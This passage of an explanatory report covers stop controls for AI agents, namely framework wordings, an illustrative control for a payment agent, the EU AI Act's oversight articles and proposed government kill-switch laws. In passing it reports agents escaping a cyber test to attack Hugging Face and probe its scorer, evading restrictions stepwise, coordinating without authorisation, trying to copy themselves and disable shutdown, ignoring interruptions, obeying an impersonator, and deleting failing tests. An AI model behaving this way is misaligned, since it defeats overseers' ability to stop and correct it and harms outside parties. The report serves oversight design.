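Two other gaps concern identity. An agent that works for one person uses that person's account, so revoking the agent's identity in a single action also locks the person out. For agents that call other agents, the university lists tracing identity as an open issue and suggests that each agent record which one called it. Without that record, nobody can find all the agents that a stop should reach. The university also says the framework is not a policy or a mandate, and the framework covers only systems that handle administrative data or high-risk data of other kinds.

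### The wordings side by side

The table compares what each text specifies about a stop. A dash means the wording described above does not specify the point. The Berkeley row is based on accounts by Stanford Law School and PPC Land.

| Wording | Who may stop | What stops | Time limit | Independence from the agent | Testing | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILCCP, Agent Kill Switch | – | The agent | "Immediate" | – | – | Saved state, unalterable log |
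| Secure Controls Framework, AAT-29.13 | Authorised users or operators | Agent activity | "Immediately" | – | – | – |
| NIST, Manage 2.4 | Staff with assigned responsibility | Any AI system not performing as intended | – | – | – | – |
| Berkeley profile | An automatic trigger, or a person as a last resort | The agent | – | Safeguards against circumvention | – | Activity logs at Levels 4 and 5 |
| Joint agency guidance, May 2026 | People at set control points, and automatic rules | Tasks under way, permissions | – | Constraints the agent can't override | Regular tests of incident plans | Logs the agent can't write to |
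| NCSC interim advice, August 2026 | Named people or groups | Agent activity, network access, link to the model | "Immediately" | Controls outside the agent's process | Regular checks of isolation | Protected logs |
| Stanford University, AISF | Authorised operator, owner or security office | Execution and all permissions | "Immediately", by a single action | Revocable identity | Before activation | Test on file |

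None of the seven wordings expressly excludes redeployment as a way to halt an agent. The four that use "immediate" or "immediately" exclude it by implication, since a release that takes half an hour isn't immediate in the ordinary sense. Manage 2.4 leaves room for it, and so does the Berkeley profile as the two articles report it. The joint guidance calls for interruption during a task, which a release could achieve only if it happened to finish while the task was still running. AWS does list redeployment as a mistake to avoid, but in non-binding design advice about switching off single tools.

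None of the frameworks sets a time limit in seconds or minutes either. A framework for every kind of organisation can't sensibly set one, because a delay that is safe for a research assistant would be disastrous for a trading program. Each company therefore has to set its own limit, but many apparently keep the framework's adverb instead.

A product from ServiceNow, which sells software for running business processes, shows how loosely the term "kill switch" can be used. ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* describes a feature that monitors how often a trigger starts an agent. In its default mode, it only sends warning e-mails. In its strictest mode, it disables the trigger on the third consecutive day above the limit. ServiceNow built the feature to prevent wasted resources and cost, and three days may be reasonable for that purpose. But a customer that answers "yes" to "Do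 your agents have a kill switch?" because of this feature has told its auditor almost nothing. At three payments a minute, the invoice agent would make 8,640 payments in two days.

### From a vague statement to an auditable one

Companies' own documents are often vaguer than the frameworks. A typical control statement is "Agents can be disabled", which an auditor can hardly fail because an employee only has to point to a switch on a settings page. The statement below replaces it for the invoice agent. It is an illustration with invented figures, and none of the frameworks prescribes it.

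> **Illustration.** The duty manager in finance, or the duty security officer if the manager doesn't answer within five minutes, can halt the invoice agent at any hour without redeploying it. The halt covers every run, every sub-agent and every payment still in the company's queue. No payment order leaves the company more than two minutes after the halt order. The halt works even if the model doesn't cooperate and the harness doesn't respond, and it holds until the finance director approves a restart. The head of finance systems owns this control and tests it every month and after any change to the agent's model, tools or credentials. At least one test a quarter takes place outside office hours. For each test, the owner records the time of the halt order, the time of the last payment order, and anything that kept running.

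The two-minute limit is based on how much the company can afford to lose. Suppose it can tolerate €50,000 of wrong payments after someone orders a halt. At €4,200 each, that is eleven payments, which the agent makes in about three minutes and forty seconds. A two-minute limit allows about six payments, or €25,200, and leaves some margin for a slow gateway.

The clock starts at the halt order because the people who operate the control can't be responsible for an alert they haven't received. But most of the harm happens before the halt order. If fifteen minutes pass between the first wrong payment and the halt order, the agent has sent 45 payments worth €189,000. The company needs either a second control statement with deadlines for detection and decision, or a spending limit that blocks payments automatically. Payment orders that have already reached the bank also need separate treatment,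 since the first statement covers only what leaves the company.

Several phrases rule out arrangements that would otherwise pass. "Without redeployment" excludes an emergency release. "Every payment still in the company's queue" excludes a stop that kills the agent but leaves the workers running. Under the condition about the harness, a stop flag alone isn't enough, so the company also needs a block at the gateway or the bank connection. Requiring approval for a restart keeps the scheduler from launching the next batch in the morning.

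An auditor can now examine design and operation separately. For design, the auditor reads the gateway's settings to check whether it can refuse payment orders while the harness is frozen. For operation, the auditor asks for twelve test records and looks for a missing month, a test that took two minutes and forty seconds, or a duty manager whose access had expired. Any of these is a finding, and the company must explain how it responded. Running the tests without paying real suppliers by mistake is a separate problem.

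A company with 200 agents can't do this for each one, because monthly tests would mean 2,400 drills a year. It could group agents that share a harness, a gateway and a credential system, test one from each group every month, and rotate the choice. The statement would then have to name the groups, and an agent outside them would need its own test or would have to wait before going live.

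## How does a stop control relate to human oversight?

A stop control is one part of human oversight, the wider set of arrangements by which people understand an AI system, watch it, correct it, stop it and answer for what it did. A duty manager who can halt an invoice agent at any hour will only do so if somebody notices a reason to, so a company can have a fast, well-tested stop and still oversee its agents badly.

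### The parts of oversight

| Part | What it means for the invoice agent | How a stop relates to it |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | The duty manager knows what the agent may pay and how it tends to fail | The stop needs some of it |
| Monitoring | Somebody sees the duplicate payments appear | The stop needs it |
| Approving | A clerk consents before a payment leaves | Separate control |
| Overriding | A clerk rejects the agent's choice of supplier and enters the right one | Separate control |
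| Stopping | The duty manager halts the agent | The stop supplies it |
| Answering for the outcome | The finance director explains the loss and makes it good | The stop's records help |

How much an operator must understand before stopping a system depends on the fault. Knight Capital's staff could have disconnected the router knowing only that a position was far over its limit. An operator needs to understand more when an agent's mistakes look like ordinary work.

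*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies the ways people's interactions with agents go wrong, including failures of monitoring and stopping. An agent can work through several steps without showing the user that one failed, or return control only after doing something consequential. In those cases the stop control may work, but nobody has a reason to use it in time. An agent can also continue after the user tries to interrupt it, which is a failure of the stop control itself.

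Oren Perez, a law professor, argues in *The Law of Stop* that stopping is narrower than oversight because a stop is for the moment when the ordinary safeguards have failed, but also broader because it doesn't always involve a person. For example, some certified flight-control systems can take control away from the crew.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act requires most of these parts for the systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text. Providers, the companies that put these systems on the market, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Providers can build oversight measures into the system or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

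Paragraph 4 lists what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- **(a)** understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- **(b)** stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- **(c)** interpret the output correctly
- **(d)** decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
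- **(e)** intervene in its operation, or interrupt it "through a ‘stop’ button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state

Article 14 requires human approval only in paragraph 5, which covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The article doesn't specify who is accountable for the outcome.

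*The Law of Stop* points out that the Act doesn't define a "safe state" or explain how a system reaches one. Suppose an agent screens job applicants and e-mails the results. If an operator shuts it down halfway through a batch of 200 rejections, only 100 applicants will have been told, and the company may not know which ones. A sensible safe state for this agent would include a record of every message sent and a hold on the rest, but the provider has to work that out for itself.

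*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) calls it naive to assume, as the article does, that overseers can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and that halting or reversing its actions is technically feasible. The criticism is weakest on halting, since a gateway can refuse the next tool call whatever the model outputs. Reversal is often impossible once an action has affected someone outside the company. Following the agent in real time may be hardest, since OpenAI's long-running model got around its restrictions in steps that could each have looked acceptable.

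### Does the Act rule out redeployment?

Article 14 doesn't mention redeployment, but its wording suggests that a stop control must work without it. Overseers must be able to interrupt the system while it is in use, and they usually can't release software. A half-hour release is also hard to describe as a procedure similar to pressing a button.

Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, supports the same reading. According to *The Law of Stop*, the recital describes an overseer who can decide "if, when and how to intervene", and built-in constraints that the system can't override.

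A provider could still argue that the Act does not require a runtime stop. Point (e) has no time limit, and "appropriate and proportionate" might excuse a slower procedure for a system that produces one report a week. Read literally, the "or" between intervening and interrupting could also let a provider offer some other form of intervention. For a fast agent, the natural reading of the Act is that it requires a runtime stop, but a vendor who claims that the Act "requires a kill switch without redeployment" is presenting an interpretation as if it were the text.

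### The deployer's part

Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. A night-shift clerk who can see a fault but has to wake a director before acting lacks that authority.

A stop mechanism has to check that whoever orders a stop has the authority to do so. *The Law of Stop* describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrator rights on the orders of a stranger, who had only changed their display name to match the owner's.

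Deployers must monitor a high-risk system according to the provider's instructions for use and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, they must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority "without undue delay", and suspend its use.

A company could suspend use without halting a run by telling its staff to start no new runs and let the current one finish, which might take all night. The phrase "without undue delay" applies to the duty to inform, and the duty to suspend has no deadline of its own. According to Perez, the deployer also has to spot risks the provider missed but has no independent means of finding them. Articles 14 and 26 together give a deployer's staff the means to stop a system and, in some cases, a duty to suspend it,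 but they don't specify who may order a halt in the middle of a run, or on what evidence.

### Which systems, and from when

High-risk systems fall into two groups. Annex III of the Act covers stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Annex I covers AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products, such as toys and medical devices, according to the law firm Cooley. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be in the first group. The invoice agent probably isn't high-risk, so the company's reasons for being able to stop it are practical.

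Adding a human approver doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the Commission's draft guidelines treat human involvement as irrelevant to the classification because it doesn't change the system's purpose.

These duties do not apply yet. The original date for Annex III systems was 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and delayed them. Articles 14 and 26 now apply from **2 December 2027** to Annex III systems and from **2 August 2028** to Annex I systems. The EU gave late technical standards as one reason for the delay. People often claim that the duties already apply, which is an understandable mistake because most of the Act's other rules did start to apply on 2 August 2026, as the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation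 of the EU AI Act* shows.

The duties apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. For agents, whether the duties apply could depend on whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change.

The Omnibus also removed machinery, where the red stop button originated, from the Act's direct scope. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

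### A thousand small changes or one large payment

An approval gate applies before an agent acts, while a stop ends a series of actions already under way. Stanford Law School's AILCCP framework lists the two as separate controls. The difference becomes clear when one agent has two very different jobs.

In this example, whose figures are invented, an agent has to reformat 1,000 supplier phone numbers, one every two seconds, and pay €400,000 for a machine. A clerk who costs €40 an hour needs 30 seconds to check a phone number and ten minutes to check the payment. The chance of a fault is 5% for the whole run of phone numbers and 0.1% for the payment. If a stop is the only control, somebody halts a faulty run after 100 wrong numbers, which cost €2 each to restore, but a wrong payment cannot be recovered.

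| | 1,000 phone numbers | One €400,000 payment |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss with only a stop | €10 | €400 |
| Cost of approving every action | €333 | about €7 |
| Better control | Stop | Approval gate |

Approving every phone number would take the clerk more than eight hours and prevent an expected loss of €10. Checking the payment costs €7 and saves €200, even if the check catches only half of all errors. A stop would save nothing on the payment, because no harmful actions follow the first.

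Small actions can also need a gate, though. If the thousand changes were to suppliers' bank account numbers, one wrong digit could misdirect every later payment to a supplier, so each change should have a gate. A company should ask how much harm an action can do before somebody can undo it. It can also combine the two controls, for example by having the clerk approve the first ten phone number changes and letting the agent make the rest under a stop control.

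An approval gate also needs a stop control, because an agent may be able to act without triggering the gate. If the agent needs consent only for payments above €10,000, it could pay for a machine in forty instalments, each below that limit, without asking anybody.

A confirmation gate should let the agent's other work continue, while an emergency stop should halt it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends asking for confirmation before high-impact actions and continuing any planned work that doesn't depend on the held action. Otherwise the gate becomes a bottleneck and the company is tempted to reduce oversight. In an emergency stop, continuing that work would be a serious fault, like the leak during a pause in Khan's LangGraph test. A company that uses one pause function for both controls will probably get one of them wrong.

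If nobody responds, an approval gate holds the action, while a stop control lets the agent keep going. Some approval screens blur this difference. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of manipulative web interfaces, participants oversaw an agent by watching a playback of its work, and letting the playback continue counted as approval. A product that works this way gives its users a stop control, even if the vendor calls it an approval step.

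### In, on or out of the loop

People often describe these arrangements by the human's role. With a human **in the loop**, the agent can't act until someone consents, as at an approval gate. With a human **on the loop**, the agent acts on its own while someone watches and can stop it. With the human **out of the loop**, nobody can intervene before the action takes effect.

People use the phrase "in the loop" differently. Crootof, Kaminski and Price, legal scholars quoted in *The Law of Stop*, count a human as "in" the loop if she "has the ability to intervene in an individual decision". That would include some supervisors whom other people would describe as "on" the loop. Because "we keep a human in the loop" could mean either arrangement, a company's policy should say what the person can do and how quickly.

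A runtime stop puts a person on the loop, but only for effects that take longer to occur than the person takes to respond. The duty manager can interrupt a long run of duplicate payments but is out of the loop for the first few, which go through before the manager can react. If the company doubles the agent's speed, more payments go through in that time, even though the manager's role and stop button haven't changed.

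### Why people don't intervene

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment on automation bias in which 2,784 participants annotated data with the help of suggestions labelled as AI, some of them wrong. Participants were less likely to correct the wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, and when they had a favourable view of AI. The experiment did not involve stopping an agent, and according to the report, the size of the bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. Still, the finding about effort is a good reason not to make operators fill in a form before halting an agent.

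*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) comes closer to the work of supervising agents. Its 36 participants oversaw agents that wrote code, some of it with silent defects, which cause no visible failure. The participants ran tests and inspected the output, but they didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely.

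The study is small and concerns only code, but it is directly relevant to stopping agents, because an overseer who feels sure the work is fine has no reason to halt it. It also suggests that a company can't judge its oversight by counting the checks people carry out.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing an agent erodes the skills needed to oversee it. As the agent becomes more reliable, its overseer does the underlying work less often and is less prepared for the rare case that matters. A finance clerk who hasn't matched an invoice by hand for two years may not recognise a subtle mismatch.

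Some overseers make the opposite mistake of distrusting automation and overriding it even when it is right. With an AI agent, that means halting runs that are going well.

People can fail to use a stop even when the danger is obvious and the button is beside them. Perez recounts an accident at a station near Boston in February 2026, when a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. A transit employee then stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. None of the riders had the job of watching the escalator. Article 26 addresses that problem by requiring deployers to assign the task to particular people, but this doesn't eliminate automation bias.

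A stop control can also leave human overseers with the blame for an agent's failures. *AI Agents Under EU Law* cites legal scholar Melanie Fink's warning that an overseer may become a "liability sponge", held responsible for failures that no overseer could realistically have prevented. For example, a night manager with a stop button but no alerts could be blamed for not stopping an agent without knowing it was failing.

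### Does an automatic halt count as human oversight?

These weaknesses are the main argument for automatic circuit breakers. In one study cited in *The Law of Stop*, a simple monitor detected 94.7% of agents' violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. An agent can take four steps in a few seconds, which is enough time for software to respond but hardly enough for a person.

The objection to counting an automatic halt as human oversight is that no person judged the situation. Article 14 concerns what "natural persons" can do, and point (d) refers to decisions they make in a particular situation, whereas a circuit breaker applies the same rule to every situation. Perez agrees that the literature on oversight doesn't cover a halt without a human, but sees this as a flaw in the idea of oversight, which "requires a human where the human is the weakest link".

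Defenders of circuit breakers reply that a person exercised control earlier, when setting the limit. Somebody decided that the invoice agent may pay out €20,000 an hour, probably using last year's payment figures and with a colleague to check the reasoning. That is likely to be a better judgment than the same person would make during an alarm at three in the morning. It also seems fairer to hold somebody responsible for a limit they had time to consider than for failing to press a button within four seconds. The Act partly supports this view because it counts measures that the provider builds into a system as oversight measures. *AI Agents Under EU Law* likewise counts limits that the deployer can adjust as a way to intervene in real time.

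A limit covers only what its author thought of, which weakens this reply. A spending cap won't trip if an agent pays the right suppliers the right amounts but also e-mails their bank details to a stranger. OpenAI was still working on a trigger for unauthorised coordination weeks after its agents had used their message board. Stanford Law School's framework includes a dry run that compares an agent's intended actions with the approved ones and blocks any mismatch, but the dry run has the same shortcoming as the framework's list of allowed actions, which somebody has to write in advance.

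A circuit breaker seems to be a form of human control in the situations its designer foresaw. It can't satisfy Article 14 on its own, because point (e) is about what an assigned person can do. A high-risk agent with automatic limits but no way for its overseer to intervene would not comply. Article 14 doesn't forbid the automatic limit from acting before the overseer does.

Whether an automatic halt counts as human oversight also depends largely on whether someone at the company decided on the limit. If the company left the vendor's default in place and no one there knows what it is, it is hard to call the halt an exercise of the company's control. Oversight also depends on whether a person decides on the restart. If an agent halts itself at a limit and resumes ten minutes later, before anyone has looked at why, no one has judged either the halt or the restart.

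## Could a government order an AI system to be stopped?

When the duty manager halts the invoice agent, the effects stay mostly within one company. A government would usually have to order the model's developer to halt the model itself, which would stop the agents of every customer who depends on it.

The United States government has already caused AI models to be halted, using a law meant for other purposes. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department issued an export control directive that led to Anthropic's two most powerful models going offline. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, recounts this in an essay and complains that officials had "no graduated options". Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes the block as temporary.

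| | A company halts its own agent | A government orders a developer to halt a model |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A duty manager | A minister or senior official |
| What stops | One agent's runs, tools and credentials | Output to every agent and user of the model |
| What they need to know first | That something looks wrong | That the legal conditions are met |
| Who pays for a mistake | The company | Mostly customers who had no problem |

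A government should need stronger evidence than a duty manager to order a stop, because other people bear the consequences if the order is mistaken. A government is also further from the agent, so it will usually act later.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

In the U.S. House of Representatives, Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which would create a power specifically to order AI systems stopped. It would apply to systems whose development took more than $100 million of computing power at US cloud prices. A company would be covered only if it operates such a system, or one that incorporates it, and offers it to outsiders through a hosted service or something similar. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Companies that provide the technology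 only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt.

The revenue test may leave new models uncovered at first. If each model counts as a separate technology, a model released in March has no revenue from the previous year, so the Act wouldn't cover it until the following January at the earliest. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could close this gap when it updates the definitions, which the bill requires it to do every year.

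DHS would have to write rules requiring each covered company to be able to do four things:

- stop inference
- terminate users' access
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that the company or DHS considers risky
- shut the technology down

The bill doesn't explain what a shutdown adds to stopping inference. It might include ending training runs or removing the model from the servers.

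DHS must also consider requiring milder measures, for use when there is evidence of a credible risk. A company might slow inference, reduce the computing power available to the model, disable one capability, or move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version.

The emergency power has a stricter trigger. The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

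- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut down
- unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- a model's concealment of its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend

So the Secretary couldn't order a halt merely because a disaster was likely. But the last item is so broad that this limit may rarely matter. Read literally, it could cover a coding assistant that deletes a failing test so that the remaining ones pass.

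An order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. The company must preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm to DHS that it has carried out the order, all "as soon as practicable". The bill sets no deadline in minutes or hours for the halt. DHS must then verify compliance through an audit, operating data, an on-site inspection or another forensic review.

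The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company also has 60 days from the order's issue to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it. The bill has no other procedure for lifting an order, and orders don't expire.

Ordinary violations carry a civil penalty of up to $2 million a day, and breaching an emergency order carries one of up to $20 million a day. The higher penalty exceeds the average daily revenue of any company with annual revenue below $7.3 billion. A larger company could afford to defy an order for a while, though DHS could ask the Attorney General to take it to court. The bill also forgives minor violations and technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering them. That might excuse a company that discovers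 its shutdown mechanism is broken only when it is needed.

### Would a test that escaped count?

A covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left a cyber test and attacked Hugging Face. The attack looks like a loss-of-control scenario, but it might not have counted as a covered incident had the Act been in force, because it began inside a test.

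The argument for counting it starts from the bill's definition of red-teaming as structured testing "in a controlled environment" that simulates real-world conditions. An agent running commands on another company's production machines has left that environment and is acting on real systems. On this reading, the exclusion stops applying once the agents get out. The exclusion is probably meant to let developers provoke bad behaviour in a laboratory without each result becoming a federal incident, and that doesn't require an exemption for harming outsiders. The sponsors also claim in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) that the bill addresses the problems behind the Hugging Face attack.

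The argument against relies on the words "or other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. If red-teaming is structured testing in a controlled environment, then structured testing can presumably take place without one, since the extra condition would otherwise add nothing. Many of OpenAI's agents apparently attacked Hugging Face to learn how the test's scorer worked, so their conduct was arguably still part of the test.

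The sponsors' statement is also weaker support than it looks. Lieu's office refers to future incidents in which a "deployed" model goes rogue, and Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* also describes the power as applying to deployed models. The text on Lieu's website is stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack and eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part, so the drafters almost certainly didn't have this attack in mind when they wrote the exclusion.

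The better reading seems to be that the attack counts, because otherwise an escaped test would be exempt even if it killed ten people. But a company facing a fine of $20 million a day could reasonably argue the opposite.

OpenAI could also have argued that the Act did not cover the model. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers systems offered to third parties and that the breach involved a model OpenAI had not released. But the definition of "covered technology" depends only on computing cost, so a company that qualifies through its commercial products might have to be able to stop every model above that cost, released or not. The rule on stopping inference refers to "a covered technology of such covered entity", which fits this reading fairly well.

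The uncertainty would weaken reporting more than emergency orders. DHS could act on its own reading, since a company's request for reconsideration doesn't suspend an order. But the company decides first whether it has had a covered incident, which it must report within 15 days. If its lawyers conclude that a test whose effects escaped the test environment doesn't count, DHS may never hear of it. Congress could fix this by excluding only conduct whose effects stay inside that environment.

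### Where the proposals stand

Lieu introduced the Kill Switch Act on 23 July as H.R. 9917, according to the official U.S. House record. On 26 November it was still in the Homeland Security Committee, Broadband Breakfast reports, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends in January. If Congress doesn't pass it by then, the bill lapses and a member would have to reintroduce it. The next Congress may be more receptive, because Democrats won both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*) and Lieu is joining the House Democratic leadership.

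The "kill switch" bill that the Senate blocked is a separate bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, sponsored by Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican (News, *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). It would require a switch in advanced models sold in the United States but let the companies decide whether to use it. On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, and Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky objected. A single objection defeats such a request, so the Senate never voted on the bill itself.

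The Stop Rogue AI Act, sponsored in the House by Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler, would have NIST write standards and guidance on finding and controlling AI agents. None of the three accounts cited here mentions a power to order a shutdown. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) dates the bill's introduction to 3 September, while the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026) gives 9 September. A week after that, WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) still listed it among bills not yet formally introduced. The most likely explanation is that the sponsors announced the bill before filing it.

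The FRONTIER Act, also before the House, does contain such a power, but it applies to AI development. WLRN reports that the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

In California, Governor Gavin Newsom's September order only asked officials and experts to recommend changes by 16 November, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. The heading of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) goes further, referring to "advancing creation of a 'kill switch'". Two years earlier, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required certain developers to keep the ability to shut their models down.

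The resulting recommendations would let California order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that developers would have to show that they can shut a model down, and would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report critical incidents. None of this is binding yet. Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom said on 23 November his administration had drafted legislation and wanted it passed within 30 days. Legislators were due back on 7 December.

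In the United Kingdom, members of both houses of Parliament proposed shutdown powers as amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed the Commons version, with the support of 11 MPs. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that this version would let a minister shut down AI systems or whole data centres in an emergency. Operators would have to install the necessary equipment and hold regular exercises, and they could challenge an order in the High Court.

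Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed the Lords version. The government resisted it, arguing that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off", according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. On 19 October the government tabled its own amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. It is probably the clause that Smith (2026) criticises in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* for giving ministers broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. Neither account mentions a shutdown power.

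### The case for a state power

A developer that stops a popular model loses revenue immediately, while much of the harm from leaving it running may fall on third parties. Hugging Face, for example, had no way to halt OpenAI's agents. A government order is meant for a developer that won't act or that disagrees about the danger.

Lieu also argues that officials will intervene in an emergency anyway, so Congress should settle the procedure beforehand. The June directive supports this. An official who can use only an export law can't easily ask a company to slow a model down or disable one capability.

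The July attack supports the case less than the sponsors suggest, because OpenAI was slow to detect it, not unwilling to stop its agents. DHS would have known even less unless somebody had told it, so prompt reporting might have helped more than the power to order a stop.

### Disruption of dependent services

A shutdown could do more harm than the fault it was meant to contain. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100,000 companies run agents on one model and a shutdown costs each of them $2,000 a day. The total is $200 million a day, twice the economic damage that would qualify as a covered incident. Paul raised a version of this objection in the Senate, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions.

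The Kill Switch Act only partly addresses the disruption a halt could cause. DHS must consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes its rules, but the provision on emergency orders ties proportionality to the incident and doesn't mention disruption from the halt itself. Moving customers to an earlier version would reduce disruption if that version lacks the fault and their agents still work with it. Under California's more careful proposal, officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and rescind the order once the danger has passed, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

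Shutting down a data centre is a blunter measure, because it may also hold hospitals' records and banks' systems. It may also fail to stop the AI model, which can run in several data centres at once, some of them abroad. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reports a call for British firms to also reduce their reliance on foreign technology. A British order to shut a data centre in Britain can't halt a model running in Texas, and British firms that need that model could lose it under an American order.

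### Copies beyond the developer's reach

A developer can stop only the copies of a model that it controls. If it has published the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, and an order to the developer won't stop them. The Kill Switch Act is aimed at hosted services, though it calls for DHS, when updating the definitions, to consider how companies make weights available. The urgent cases Lieu cited when he pressed for the bill in August were hacks by "closed-weight" models, whose developers keep the weights to themselves (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

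Thieves could also steal the weights, or the model could copy itself. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* warns that models have been caught trying to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable the switch. A supporter of the bill, quoted by Lieu's office, says such attempts occurred in controlled testing, so they are evidence of a possible danger but don't show that any copies have escaped. A large model also needs expensive servers, which are physical equipment a government could look for. The British proposal has an advantage here because an order to a data centre could stop a copy regardless of who put it there, if officials knew which data centre to shut.

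### Misuse of the power

A government in dispute with an AI company could use a shutdown order to punish it or to favour a competitor. Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary must consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence but doesn't need anyone's agreement. The definition of loss of control also leaves much to judgment. The Secretary must report each order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline. A court might overturn an order after the company's customers have moved elsewhere.

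Kennedy's approach avoids this danger by leaving the switch with the company, but then nobody else can act if the company refuses to use it. A narrower definition and an automatic expiry would probably be better remedies. An order could lapse after seven days, for example, unless a court extended it.

Attackers would also want to control a government kill switch. The Kill Switch Act reduces that risk by having the company carry out the order. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that DHS would get neither a universal switch nor direct access to developers' servers. Companies would still have to check that an order was genuine, as they would with a stop order from their own staff.

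### Why a business still needs its own stop

If the developer of the invoice agent's model complies fully with the Kill Switch Act, it can suspend the company's account. Of the capabilities the bill requires, this is the closest to what the company needs. But the developer's duty is to DHS, and the bill gives customers no right to demand a suspension. The Secretary is unlikely to issue an order over duplicate supplier payments.

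Even a prompt suspension would be a poor solution. The developer sees requests from an account that several of the company's agents may share, so suspending it could also halt the agents that answer customers. Like any other block on inference, it would not cancel queued payments or revoke the agent's bank credentials.

The Stop Rogue AI Act is more relevant to the company's problem because it concerns agents operating inside an organisation's own networks. But guidance from NIST would only help the company build a stop, and somebody at the company would still have to install it and know how to use it.

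A state order could also halt an agent that is working properly for the company using it. The developer's notice may arrive after the halt, so the company should plan for this as it would for any sudden outage, for example by having a clerk ready to pay urgent invoices by hand.

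## How can an organisation show that its stop control works?

A company that has built its own stop control can only show that it works by using it, preferably before an emergency. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary advice published in October by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, recommends drills that cover detection, response, recovery and reporting. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate very capable agents, though the agencies say it may also apply to companies that deploy them. NIST still plans to write broader guidance on incidents involving agents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, so for now a company has to work out most of the test procedure itself.

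### A complete drill

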